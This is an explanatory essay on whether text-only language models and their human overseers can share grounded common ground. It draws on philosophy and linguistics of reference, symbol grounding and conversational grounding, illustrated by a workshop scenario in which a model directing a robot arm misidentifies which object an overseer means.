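# Whether Text-Only Language Models Can Share Grounded Common Ground with Human Overseers

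## Common ground, grounding and text-only models

Common ground is what the parties to a joint activity know, believe or perceive and assume they share. Much of it comes from perceiving the same surroundings and attending to the same things in them, as two people do when they carry a table downstairs. Language models are AI systems that produce text, and some are trained only on text and receive only text as input. Overseers are the people who instruct these models, judge their work and correct them. Researchers disagree about whether an overseer and a text-only model can have common ground about the physical things around the overseer. Some hold that this requires perception, others that text already conveys enough about the human world, and others that it depends mainly on interaction between the two parties, whatever senses they have.

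Suppose an overseer stands at a workshop bench while a text-only model directs a robot arm that does the lifting. Separate software monitors the bench through a camera and sends the model a written scene description every few seconds, each replacing the last. The latest description lists a glass jar four centimeters from the front edge, a steel bracket nine centimeters from the front edge, and a chisel in the middle. The arm has just knocked the bench, and the overseer heard a scrape and saw the bracket slide. She types, "move that one away from the edge."

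She means the bracket. She can see and hear it, and she remembers the last two seconds. The model has a list of objects and distances, the messages she has typed so far, and what it learned about benches, glass and edges from its training text. The list gives positions at one moment, so it doesn't show that the bracket is sliding. On that evidence, the jar is the more sensible guess because it is closer to the edge and would break, so the arm moves the jar instead of the bracket.

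### From matching beliefs to common ground

The idea of common ground grew out of a guessing puzzle that the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960. Two players each name heads or tails, and both win only if they match. They look for an option that each can expect the other to pick because it stands out, which Schelling called a focal point. The philosopher David Lewis built on this in 1969. If two people agree to meet at a museum at noon, the agreement gives both of them a basis for treating the time and place as common knowledge, and Lewis argued that a language is in large part a system of conventions that also rest on common knowledge. In 1978 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker applied the notion to everyday conversation. On his account, a speaker presupposes what she takes to be common ground, and each new utterance updates it. The psychologist Herbert Clark tells this history in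 *Common Ground* (2025), and he counts shared perceptions and assumptions as common ground along with shared knowledge and belief.

Matching beliefs do not suffice. Clark's earlier book, *Using Language* (1996), takes over from Lewis a definition that shows what else the parties need. A proposition *p* is common ground for the members of a group if there is some basis *b* such that:

1. every member has information that *b* holds;
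2. *b* indicates to every member that every member has that information;
3. *b* indicates to every member that *p*.

Clark's example is a father and son on a beach, looking together at a conch shell. The basis for their common ground is the scene, which includes both the shell and each person's awareness of the scene. Without that awareness, they would not have common ground. For example, the father and son might both believe that the father will be home at six, each because of a note he left himself, without having read the other's note. Their beliefs would agree, but neither would have a good reason to treat the matter as common ground.

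In the workshop, the overseer believes that the bracket is near the edge because she sees it, while the model has the same information because software wrote it down. If she doesn't know about the scene descriptions, she and the model are like the father and son with their separate notes. They agree about the bracket, but she can't rely on that agreement.

### "I know that you know that I know"

Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, use an example to show why the second condition is needed. Ann and Bob read the early edition of the newspaper together, which says that *A Day at the Races* is on at the Roxy. A late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*, and Ann sees it. She then asks Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight. If Bob has missed the correction, he will think of the wrong film, so Ann has to know that Bob knows about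 it. In another version, Bob sees the correction and circles it in red, and Ann finds his circle, but Bob doesn't know that she has seen the late edition. He will suppose that she means the film they talked about in the morning, so Ann also has to know that Bob knows that she knows about the correction. Clark and Marshall continue to a fifth version and give a procedure for constructing another whenever the list of conditions seems long enough.

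The paradox is that people refer to films, jars and brackets in a second or two, even though the list of conditions is endless and each takes some time to check. Clark and Marshall doubt that people normally check the first few conditions and stop, because statements of this form are hard for anyone to hold in mind, especially past the fourth. In one study, no more than half of twelve-year-olds could handle even the second, although children of six to eight already use phrases like "the dog" correctly much of the time. Clark calculates that the first four lines of the list amount to 30 separate propositions for two people and over 11,000 for ten.

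Clark and Marshall propose that people look for a single piece of evidence from which all the conditions would follow. For example, Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, each looking at the candle and seeing the other look. If Ann assumes that Bob is rational and is attending at the same time as she is, she can conclude that he knows about the candle, that he knows she knows, and so on. She doesn't have to work through each step, because she could derive any of them if needed. The weaker the evidence, the more the parties must assume to reach the same conclusion. Clark and Marshall identify three main sources of evidence: community membership, earlier talk, and copresence, in which the parties can perceive the same things and each other perceiving them.

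### The three sources in the workshop

**Community membership.** People who recognize each other as members of a community take for granted whatever everyone in it knows. Educated Americans assume that other educated Americans know who the first president was, and accomplished pianists assume that other accomplished pianists know much more than that about scales. Both people must assume that they belong to the community and that every member has the knowledge. People can be good judges of the second assumption. *Using Language* reports a study in which Columbia University students rated how recognizable fifteen public figures would be to other students there, and the ratings correlated at .95 with how many could name the faces.

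A text-only model knows much of what English-speaking adults know, including that glass breaks and that things near edges fall. But Clark argues that chatbots belong to no cultural community except that of English speakers, so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether quarks are a safe topic. This is badly out of date as a claim about what chatbots can discuss, but it holds up better as a claim about what the physicist is entitled to assume beforehand. People can infer from a colleague's degree that the colleague knows a whole body of material, but an overseer has no such credential for judging where a model's knowledge ends. Clark thinks people cope by pretending that the chatbot is a real agent of a nonstandard type and trying to build common ground that suits it. *Using Language* adds a kind of community knowledge that a text-only model may be unable to gain at all, such as the feel of cold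 wind on a skier's face, which Clark thinks nobody can understand without having experienced it.

Earlier talk can establish common ground. If Ann tells Bob that she bought a candle yesterday, she can then say that *the* candle was expensive, and he will know which one she means. Clark and Marshall call this linguistic copresence. They rank it below physical copresence because Bob must also understand that Ann is sincerely asserting that some candle exists, and because the mention and the later reference can never happen at the same instant. It is still a text-only model's best source of common ground about particular things. If the overseer had first typed "the bracket just slid," the model would have had no trouble with her next message.

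Earlier talk can serve as a shared basis because both parties were present for it. The scene description reaches the model in the same form as the overseer's messages, but if she does not see it, it informs the model without adding to their common ground. If the software had recorded the slide, the model might have correctly picked the bracket, but she would have had no good reason to expect it to. Showing her the description on a screen would change her position more than the model's, because she would then know what the model had been told.

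**Copresence.** The overseer is physically with the bracket, but the model is not. The candle assumptions are all hard to make here, because the description may be some seconds old and contains nothing about where she is looking, and she can't watch the model look at anything. Yet her wording relies on copresence. Clark and Marshall treat words like "that" as tools for pointing, typically used when speaker and hearer can both look at the thing. Clark, Schreuder and Buttrick (1983), in *Common ground and the understanding of demonstrative reference*, concluded from experiments that understanding such words generally requires common ground.

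The same short sentence contains one phrase that the model can't resolve from text and another, "the edge," that it can. She has not mentioned the bench either, but everyone knows that benches have edges, and the description mentions the front one. Clark and Marshall would call this indirect copresence, a mixture in which general knowledge fills in a part or property of something already established.

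*Using Language* offers a likely reason why a competent person would type "that one" to a machine that can't see. People overestimate how widely others share their knowledge. In the Columbia study, about half the students could identify General Alexander Haig from a photograph, and those students thought he was far more recognizable than the others did. Similarly, an overseer who has just watched a bracket slide will find it hard to imagine not having seen it.

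Even people in the same room may lack common ground about what they can both perceive, because they may attend to different parts of it or see the same part as different things. *Dissecting Common Ground* tests Clark and Marshall's account on an exchange in a teaching hospital's operating room, where the participants had to repair a reference during endoscopic surgery and learning to recognize the relevant structures was part of the work. A live camera feed would therefore narrow the gap in the workshop but might not close it.

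### Two things called grounding

The literature uses "grounding" for two different things, which Anikina, Leippert and Ostermann distinguish in *Building Common Ground in Dialogue*, following the linguist Staffan Larsson. Symbol grounding is the connection between a word or internal representation and the thing in the world it is about. Stevan Harnad named the problem in 1990, asking how symbols could mean anything if they were connected only to other symbols. Conversational grounding is how speakers establish that they understand each other, by asking, confirming and repairing. In Clark's example, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "Have a car?", he says "Yeah," and she then answers no. Until she has checked the question, neither of them can treat it as common ground. Speakers stop this process when they have understood each other well enough for their current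 purpose.

This confusion affects what researchers build. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021), in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, found that NLP researchers use "grounding" for almost any linking of text to data or images, whereas cognitive scientists mean the process by which two speakers establish common ground. Most NLP work uses what they call static grounding. For example, a person asks about the weather, the system looks it up in a database, and everyone treats the database as the common ground. In dynamic grounding, the two parties must first build common ground through questions and corrections before a lookup is useful. Clark and Marshall had noticed the same shortcut in Terry Winograd's 1972 program, in which a person gives orders to a computer "robot." The person has all the information the robot has, so the program never has to handle a difference between them, as it would in the workshop.

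Either kind of grounding can succeed while the other fails. If the model asks "the jar or the bracket?", the overseer answers "the bracket," and the model confirms, the conversation has gone faultlessly. But if the camera software has mistaken a hinge for the bracket, the arm will still pick up the hinge. Conversely, a vision system that labels every object on the bench correctly but never asks anything has no way to find out which object the overseer meant.

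Grounded common ground requires both symbol grounding and conversational grounding. It is common ground about things in the world, and it rests on perception or some other reliable connection to them, not only on shared wording. For example, both parties must connect the word "bracket" to the same piece of steel, which conversational grounding alone does not ensure, and each must be able to count on the other having that connection, which symbol grounding alone does not ensure. The definition leaves open whether the connection must run through the model's own senses. An accurate scene description might be enough if the overseer knows it is accurate, and much of the disagreement about text-only models is over whether it is enough.

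### Joint attention and what stands out

Joint attention is two parties attending to the same thing, each aware that the other is too. It comes before language. *Demonstration and Communication* (2019) notes that children who can't yet speak manage it by pointing, nudging and steering other people's gaze, and much of the case that common ground begins in interaction rests on experiments with infants. Chandu and colleagues distinguish a dyadic form, which involves only the two parties, from a triadic form, which also includes a thing to look at or point to. A typed exchange is dyadic, and an object enters it only if somebody puts it into words.

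*Using Language* describes three ways in which people come to attend to the same thing. One person gestures at it, one person notices what the other is already looking at and comments on it, or something happens that nobody could miss, such as a scream from the next room. In the last case, neither person has to signal the other. Each relies on the general belief that loud noises get people's attention, and applies it to the noise they have both just heard.

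That belief and that noise illustrate two kinds of salience. General salience is what tends to stand out to people in a given kind of situation, such as a sudden noise, the one red tile in a white floor, or a glass jar near a drop. Schelling's focal points depend on it. Present salience is what stands out to a particular person at a particular moment, which for the overseer is the bracket that moved. The two usually coincide, but they differ when one party has missed something that happened. If nothing had slid, "that one" would very probably have meant the jar, and the model's guess would have been right.

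Text could in principle supply a good deal of general salience, since people constantly write about what caught their eye. Present salience depends on an event and on a person's relation to it, which text read beforehand can't contain. A model may have learned that a scrape makes people look round, but it does not perceive the scrape itself. Conversation offers partial remedies, because the model can ask questions and the overseer can say more. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, observe that people acting together have to update their common ground moment by moment, and that how much effort this takes depends on the medium.

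### Which models still take only text

Strictly, a text-only model is trained only on text and accepts only text as input, with no images, sound or bodily action. Prominent models of this kind were still in use in the summer of 2026. On August 21, Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Unveils Test Model to Rival Anthropic’s Opus 4.8* (2026), a Bloomberg story, described V4 Flash as the flagship text-only model of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The story reported on an experimental version that accepts images. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek 多模态模型上新* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company said this version matched V4 Flash on text and added visual understanding. Miranda (2026), in *DeepSeek presenta una IA que interpreta imágenes*, put its reading of pictures and screenshots close to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which implies that Opus 4.8 also accepts images.

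Three weeks later, on September 10, DeepSeek (2026) replaced its text-only flagship with V4.1-Flash, which takes images natively. It retired V4 Flash and the experimental version, and began phasing out the larger V4-Pro. From September 14, requests for any of these older models went to V4.1-Flash. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), devotes a section to the new model's multimodal architecture, which includes a vision component, and DeepSeek lists the downloadable version as taking images and text and returning text. The company also open-sourced the V4 generation, so people who have copies can keep running the text-only model.

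Retiring such models does not solve the problem, because a model that can accept images may still receive only text. If V4.1-Flash were put in the workshop and the rest of the system stayed the same, it would get the same written descriptions as before. It has presumably learned something from pictures about how brackets look, but it still could not see this one. "Text-only" can therefore mean that a model was trained without perception, that it has no perceptual input now, or both. Arguments about whether words can have meaning for a model mostly concern the lack of perception in training, whereas the difficulty with the overseer's "that one" comes from the lack of perceptual input now.

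Models that receive captions, sensor logs or the results of software tools are an intermediate case. Everything reaches them as text, but some of that text depends on the current state of the world, unlike the text of a novel or an encyclopedia. If the bracket moves, the next description changes. This connects the model to the bench, but through a channel that someone else designed, and the designer decided what to record. In the workshop, the designer chose to record positions but not movement, sound or the direction of the overseer's gaze.

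How much text-only input limits a model depends on the task. Anikina and colleagues cite a proposal that a task is multimodal only if converting one form of input into another would lose information the task needs. By that test, a list of distances can replace the camera image when the instruction is "move whatever is nearest the front edge." For "move the one that just slid," the software would also need to log movement. Even a photograph of the bench would not be enough for "move that one," because it would not show the person looking at the bench. Sometimes the human is the one who can't see the scene. The same survey mentions search-and-rescue work in which the operator is "situationally blind" and depends on a system at the scene to describe it.

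## The view that shared common ground requires perception

On this view, a text-only model and an overseer can't have common ground about jars and brackets, however well they talk about them. The argument is that grounded common ground requires both parties to connect their words to the same things, and that a system can get that connection only by perceiving things and acting on them, at least to begin with. A text-only model has never done either. The first premise follows from the definition, so the dispute is over the second, and it remains open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether a model understands what it reads and writes.

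### A dictionary in an unknown language

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters. Learning a second language this way would be very hard but perhaps possible. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in similar conditions because they already had a language and could guess what the writers were likely to write about. Harnad thinks learning a first language this way would be impossible, because the learner would have no such knowledge to guess from. More text would not help, and he extends the claim in a footnote to all of Chinese literature. A text-only model is in the same position as the first-language learner.

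Harnad's proposed solution starts from the senses. A child sees many horses, hears corrections, and picks up the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" attaches to those features. Once the child has learned "stripes" in the same way, an adult can say that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and the child can recognize the first zebra she meets. On this view, people need to learn only a base of words through perception, and can then talk about things they have never perceived. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) estimates the size of that base by treating a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to the words it helps define. The smallest sets of words that can define all the others have about 1,000 members each, and any one of these many sets could serve as the base.

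A text-only model could describe a zebra as a striped horse to an overseer who has never seen one. She already knows what horses and stripes look like, so the description would ground the word "zebra" for her, as a dictionary definition would, even though the model lacks that grounding itself. On Harnad's account, the model couldn't learn the word from her in the same way, because none of its words is grounded in perception.

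An obvious objection is that text-only models perform too well for this view to be true. In 1990 Harnad expected blunders to expose ungrounded programs. For example, a program might answer questions about a scene but not know that a phone still exists after the caller hangs up and leaves the room. Programmers could add more rules, but the program would always make other blunders. Text-only models now handle questions like this easily, though nobody wrote rules for them. Harnad admits this surprised him and offers some hunches about regularities that appear in language at very large scale, but he doesn't think such performance settles the matter. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a later exchange with another chatbot, he maintains that a model could describe a thing better than any textbook and still not know what the word refers to, unless it were also a robot that could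 interact with things as people do.

Harnad's 1990 argument concerned programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he exempted neural networks. One might also object, then, that the argument doesn't cover language models, which are neural networks. But he wanted networks to link names to sensory input, and a text-only model receives only words.

A footnote in the 1990 paper is more useful to an overseer. In it, Harnad says that grounding is a problem for theories of the mind, and that engineers would have no reason to ask for more if symbols alone produced all the performance they wanted. The overseer therefore needs to know whether the job involves picking out objects. In the workshop it does, and the camera software picks them out. Harnad warned against treating that part as a mere attachment, because finding the objects that words refer to is most of the difficulty.

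### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the argument to language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker uses the expression to convey or accomplish. Understanding means recovering *i* from *e*. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. A system trained only to predict strings is given only *e*, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how the two are related.

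Their illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages over an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said about similar-sounding projects. A may well accept this. Finally, when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

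A mistakenly takes the friendly reply about the catapult as evidence that B has read the instructions and knows what she is talking about, and she would treat that as common ground in her next message. The reply would be fair evidence of this if it came from a person, but coming from the octopus it shows only that such replies usually follow such messages. An overseer who reads "Understood, moving it now" from a text-only model has the same problem.

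The octopus gives no useful advice about the bear, and it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. More text helps with the first failure. Bender and Koller tested for that failure in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. When prompted about the bear, it produced advice to punch the animal with a stick and run to the store. Given "Three plus five equals," it produced seven, six, ten and five in four attempts and no number in another. They argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM," a model trained only to predict strings. They were wrong, since later models trained on far more text do such sums easily. Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears and sticks.

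The octopus had far less to learn from than these models. Bender and Koller anticipate this objection by letting it listen for as long as it likes. But listening longer to the same two people mostly yields more small talk, while a modern model has read survival manuals, engineering textbooks and accounts of bear attacks. They also reply that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many responses. That follows only if memorizing is the only alternative to understanding, and a model can instead generalize from what it has read about levers and rope. However, companies train chatbots further on human judgments and on tasks with checkable answers. Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn some meaning from data that goes beyond form, so the success of these chatbots is weaker evidence against their view than the sums are.

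The second failure is harder to answer. Reading about coconuts for another century wouldn't by itself let the octopus hand one over.

### What a learner can recover from assertions

Bender and Koller make a parallel claim that a model trained only on program code can't learn what the code does when it runs. Colleagues pointed out that code often contains tests, such as a line after `x = 3` asserting that `x` equals 3. Bender and Koller accept that such tests provide partial grounding, but only to a learner that its developers have equipped to recognize them. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner with unlimited data could learn from such assertions.

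Their learner may ask, as often as it likes, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. From the answers it must build a representation μ(*e*) of each expression *e*. A second program, δ, can't ask anything. It sees only two representations and a context κ, and must say whether the expressions are equal there. Writing ⟦*e* | κ⟧ for the value of *e* in κ, the learner succeeds if, for all valid expressions and contexts,

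⟦*e* | κ⟧ = ⟦*e′* | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(*e*), μ(*e′*) | κ) is true.

Suppose first that an expression has the same value wherever it validly appears, as "2+6" is always 8 in ordinary arithmetic. Merrill and colleagues call this strong transparency, and they prove that the learner can succeed under it. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each equals the target, and stores the position of the first that does. The search must end, because it reaches the target itself if nothing else matches first. It stops at the same string for two expressions exactly when their values are equal, so δ only has to compare the stored positions.

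For the case where values depend on context, Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that differ only in a hidden number *M*, which may be infinite. One program prints whether *n* is less than *M*, and another prints "True." If the learner tries values of *n* up to 1,000 and finds that the two outputs always match, *M* could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001, in which case the outputs differ when *n* is 1,001. Wherever the learner stops, some finite *M* would have produced the same results as an infinite one. No algorithm can therefore succeed for the whole family, and in this sense the task is uncomputable.

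*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tests the same contrast in practice. Models trained only on expressions from a strongly transparent logic language learned to compare and evaluate them. They had difficulty when the researchers removed only the transparency.

This supports the perception view less than it may appear to. The learner must be right in every case, a standard that people don't meet either. If *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find *M* by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions for a limit of a million. The learner also lacks *M* rather than perception, so a sighted person who heard the same answers would be just as stuck. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those languages to be harder.

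They do discuss the word "that." Their proof covers only expressions whose value depends on the surrounding text, whereas the value of "that" can depend on the state of the world, which their learner can't query. They suspect this makes learning harder or impossible, but leave the proof to future work. In the workshop case, the text the model received did not determine what "that one" meant, so no theorem is needed.

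### Four colors on a wheel

Even when Merrill and colleagues' learner succeeds, it learns only which expressions have the same meaning and which differ. It gives "2+6" and "8" the same number, but that number is a position in a list of strings, not a count of eight things. A small example with colors helps show whether a learner could use this pattern to work out what the expressions refer to.

Suppose a woman has four paint samples and four color words that she doesn't know. The samples form a wheel, with yellow next to green, green next to blue, blue next to red, and red next to yellow. She reads text that tells her only which words name neighboring colors. Of the 24 ways to pair the words with the samples, eight fit what she has read, because she can put the first word on any of the four samples and then place the others in either direction around the wheel. More text about neighbors would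 not rule out any of the eight.

Then she reads that yellow is the lightest. That fixes "yellow" and also "blue," which must go opposite it. Two pairings remain, because "red" and "green" could still be swapped. Another fact about blue wouldn't help, but "red is warmer than green" would leave only one pairing.

Real language has far fewer symmetries than the wheel. People write about blood, grass, ripe fruit and traffic lights, and swapping "red" and "green" throughout would make much of what they write false. Because a language has thousands of words related in many ways, there may well be only one good way to match its whole vocabulary to the world. This is a good answer to the claim that text always leaves many matchings open.

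It doesn't answer the other difficulty. The woman could use "yellow is the lightest" because she could see which sample was lightest and knew what "lightest" meant. A text-only model has no samples, and "lightest" is one more word in its network. It could still correctly translate all its color words into another set of symbols, such as the French color words or the codes that a screen uses. Bender and Koller discuss systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without examples of translated sentences. They concede that high accuracy would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. The wheel makes that suggestion plausible, because two patterns of words can fit each other perfectly whether or not either is connected to colors.

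But a small amount of contact with the world may help a lot with grounding. Louwerse (2026), in *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics*, measured a similar effect using 15 very pleasant words, such as "happiness," and 15 very unpleasant ones, such as "maggot." With no other information, whether a word is pleasant or unpleasant carries one bit of uncertainty, as a coin toss does. Word vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which words appear, place similar words together, but they don't show which group is the pleasant one, so the full bit remained. Louwerse then revealed the labels of two randomly chosen words and gave every other word the label of its nearest labeled neighbor. The average uncertainty fell to 0.674 bits. Without the vectors, the two labels would have left about 0.93 bits.

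Text is not perfectly symmetric even here, because the pleasant words in the list tended to be more common. But a learner could use this to tell which group was which only if it already knew that people write more about pleasant things. Louwerse's "grounded" words also got their labels from people's ratings, so the experiment measures how far a few labels spread through a vocabulary, not how a word becomes connected to a feeling. Using extreme words probably also made the sorting easier. Still, the result suggests that a system trained mostly on text might need perception for only a small part of its vocabulary, which agrees with Harnad's estimate for dictionaries.

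### Relying on what people have already grounded

If models have no contact with the world, their competence needs another explanation. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the grounding problem by relying on text that people have already grounded. The people who wrote "snow is white" had mostly seen snow and could be asked to justify what they wrote, so their sentences contain regularities that reflect the world. Floridi and his coauthors write that "inheritance is not possession", since a model can reproduce these regularities without any contact with the world.

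They set out two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person consults texts and interprets them, and can also draw on experience. On the other route, a person writes a prompt, the model computes an output, and a person interprets it. Experience has no place on the model's part of that route. For a person in situation *h*, Floridi and colleagues count the model's answer as sound if

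P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

which means that every claim in the answer is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable texts. By this standard, moving the jar was a sound guess, since a careful reader of the scene description would have made it too. The overseer knew better because of experience, which the standard leaves out.

People also rely on others' grounding. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France have not checked, and Floridi and colleagues accept that testimony and membership in a community can connect a person to Paris. They need to explain why a similar chain can't connect a model. Their reason is presumably that a human reader has seen some city, even if not Paris, which is Harnad's point about building meaning from the bottom up. Externalist theories of reference, on which a word can refer through its history in a community, would give that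 experience less weight.

Floridi and colleagues also consider Mollo and Millière's proposal that training on human feedback, and in some domains even training on text alone, might give a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world. They answer that any such tracking derives from the grounding in the text. That may be true, but common ground requires a connection to the world that is reliable and that the overseer has good reason to rely on, whether or not it is original. A derived connection could meet that requirement for facts about glass or Paris that have changed little since people wrote them down.

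Others doubt that grounding is all or nothing. *Understanding AI* (2024) distinguishes functional, social and causal grounding, treats each as a matter of degree, and credits models with an elementary understanding of language. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* also treats understanding as a matter of degree, but describes text-only models as completely ungrounded. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, thinks it is premature to rule models out as accounts of human language on this basis, and would rather study what goes on inside them.

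The account by Floridi and colleagues doesn't fit the workshop's scene descriptions very well, because the descriptions come from a camera and no person grounded them beforehand. Floridi and colleagues allow that systems with cameras or robot bodies might partly solve the grounding problem, but they object that such systems only process digital representations of sensor data. A brain also works on signals from the eyes, so this can't be the whole difference between a brain and such a system. The perception view is right that the model needs some current connection to the bench, but a camera and software can supply one even if the model itself can't see.

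## The view that text carries enough of the human world

A text-only model has never seen a bracket, but many of the people who wrote its training text have. On the second view, that connection is enough. Its defenders give three arguments, any of which could succeed if the others failed. The first is that a model's words may refer to things because of how people have used those words. The second is that a model's internal states may have acquired the function of tracking the world. The third is that the patterns of language as a whole may match the patterns of what people experience.

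### Luke, Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two cases. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke could only be wrong about Peano if his word "Peano" refers to Peano.

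Yet Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong. If a name referred to whoever best fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel. The philosopher Saul Kripke explained such cases by the way names are passed on. Somebody gave Peano the name, others picked it up, and Luke's use of it traces back through them to the man. Hilary Putnam, another philosopher, made a related point about trees. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech," she is mistaken. Her word refers to beeches because her community has long used it for them, and because she would defer to people who know the difference.

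Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model that learns about Peano from the same sentence and repeats the mistake is in a position more like Luke's than the ants'. People have used the words in training text to refer to things, and that history can fix what the words refer to even if the learner knows nothing about it. This counts against the suggestion, from Harnad's dictionary and Bender and Koller's octopus, that a text-only learner receives nothing but shapes. Floridi and colleagues' remark that inheritance is not possession seems right about experience but is less convincing about reference, since almost everyone who can refer to Peano has inherited the ability.

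Luke also intends to talk about Peano, however, and a model may not intend anything. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a thick and a thin version of this objection. On the thick version, a speaker must intend the word to pick out whatever fits her beliefs, which Luke's case rules out. On the thin version, she need only intend to use the word as her community does. Luke has this intention, unlike the ants. Small children have it too, though they couldn't explain what a speech community is, so the intention can be implicit. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even that, and ask only that nobody hold models to a standard that children would fail.

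Their last example is Izzy, an imagined man who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages from his brainwaves. In time he writes fairly normal English, including "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that when he writes "Peano", he refers to the mathematician Peano. This is good evidence that reference doesn't require senses. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy has a human brain and plainly wants to leave, so nobody doubts that he means something by his messages.

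*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that models join the chain. It argues that training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which, much as a researcher might count the "and"s in philosophy books without caring what the philosophers meant. The comparison is too weak, because a model retains a good deal of what the philosophers wrote about, which a count of "and"s discards. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's description of its own workings, which is poor evidence. It still concludes that a model's words refer, because the model's designers built it to produce true sentences. A thermostat that displays "70.3 F" gives the temperature without intending anything, and the camera software in the workshop reports the bracket's position in the same way.

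If either account is right, reference is easy to achieve, which limits how useful it is to an overseer. Suppose she asks a gardener who can't tell elms from beeches to cut down the beech. He says he will cut down the beech, and his word "beech" does refer to beeches, but he may still cut down the elm.

### States with a job to do

A model's words could refer to things because of how a community uses those words, regardless of what happens inside the model. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the model's internal states can also be about things without a person interpreting them that way.

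Coelho Mollo and Millière first separate five things that people call grounding. The word "dog" can be connected to dogs (referential grounding), to a stored image of a dog (sensorimotor grounding), to other words such as "pet" (relational grounding), or to a database of facts about dogs (epistemic grounding). The fifth kind is conversational grounding, which they call communicative. They argue that only referential grounding lets a learner escape Harnad's dictionary, because the others connect one representation to another. They object to Harnad's own solution for the same reason, since connecting "dog" to an image doesn't explain what makes the image about dogs.

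Their answer comes from philosophical theories of how brain states represent things. It sets two conditions for a state to represent a thing. First, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use that information. Second, carrying that information must be the state's function, which makes it possible for the state to be wrong. The function of hearts is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why hearts still exist. Similarly, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. If an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene.

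Models get their information secondhand, through what people wrote. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people also know about enriched uranium only secondhand and can still think about it. It is harder to establish that a model's internal states have the function of carrying information about the world. In the first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It is scored only on whether it predicts the right token, regardless of whether the sentence is true.

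Later training can add a different standard. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the more accurate one, and developers then adjust the model to make such answers more likely. This strengthens internal states that help produce true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the function of tracking the world. A model can have such states and still make many mistakes, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

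The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly minor procedure, which isn't what makes models impressive, should decide whether they mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and meaning something are separate, since simple organisms have states that represent things and an impressive machine might have none. A more practical worry is that judges can only reward what looks true to them. If they are mistaken or can't check, training will favor states that track their opinions.

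Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that predicting text can sometimes be enough without any judges. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on move records from the board game Othello. It developed internal states that encode whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When researchers changed one of these states to encode an opponent's piece as the player's own, the model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited domains, because most text, unlike a game, doesn't have a few fixed rules.

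Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, treat grounding as relative to a task. One of their tests is whether success at the task shaped the system's internal states. They conclude that language models fail this test for tasks in the world, such as picking up the red mug to the left of the bowl, unless the models interact with the world. Training a model to give accurate answers about chemistry may give it states with the function of tracking chemical facts, but success at picking up mugs didn't shape those states. The two papers could therefore both be right, because they concern different tasks.

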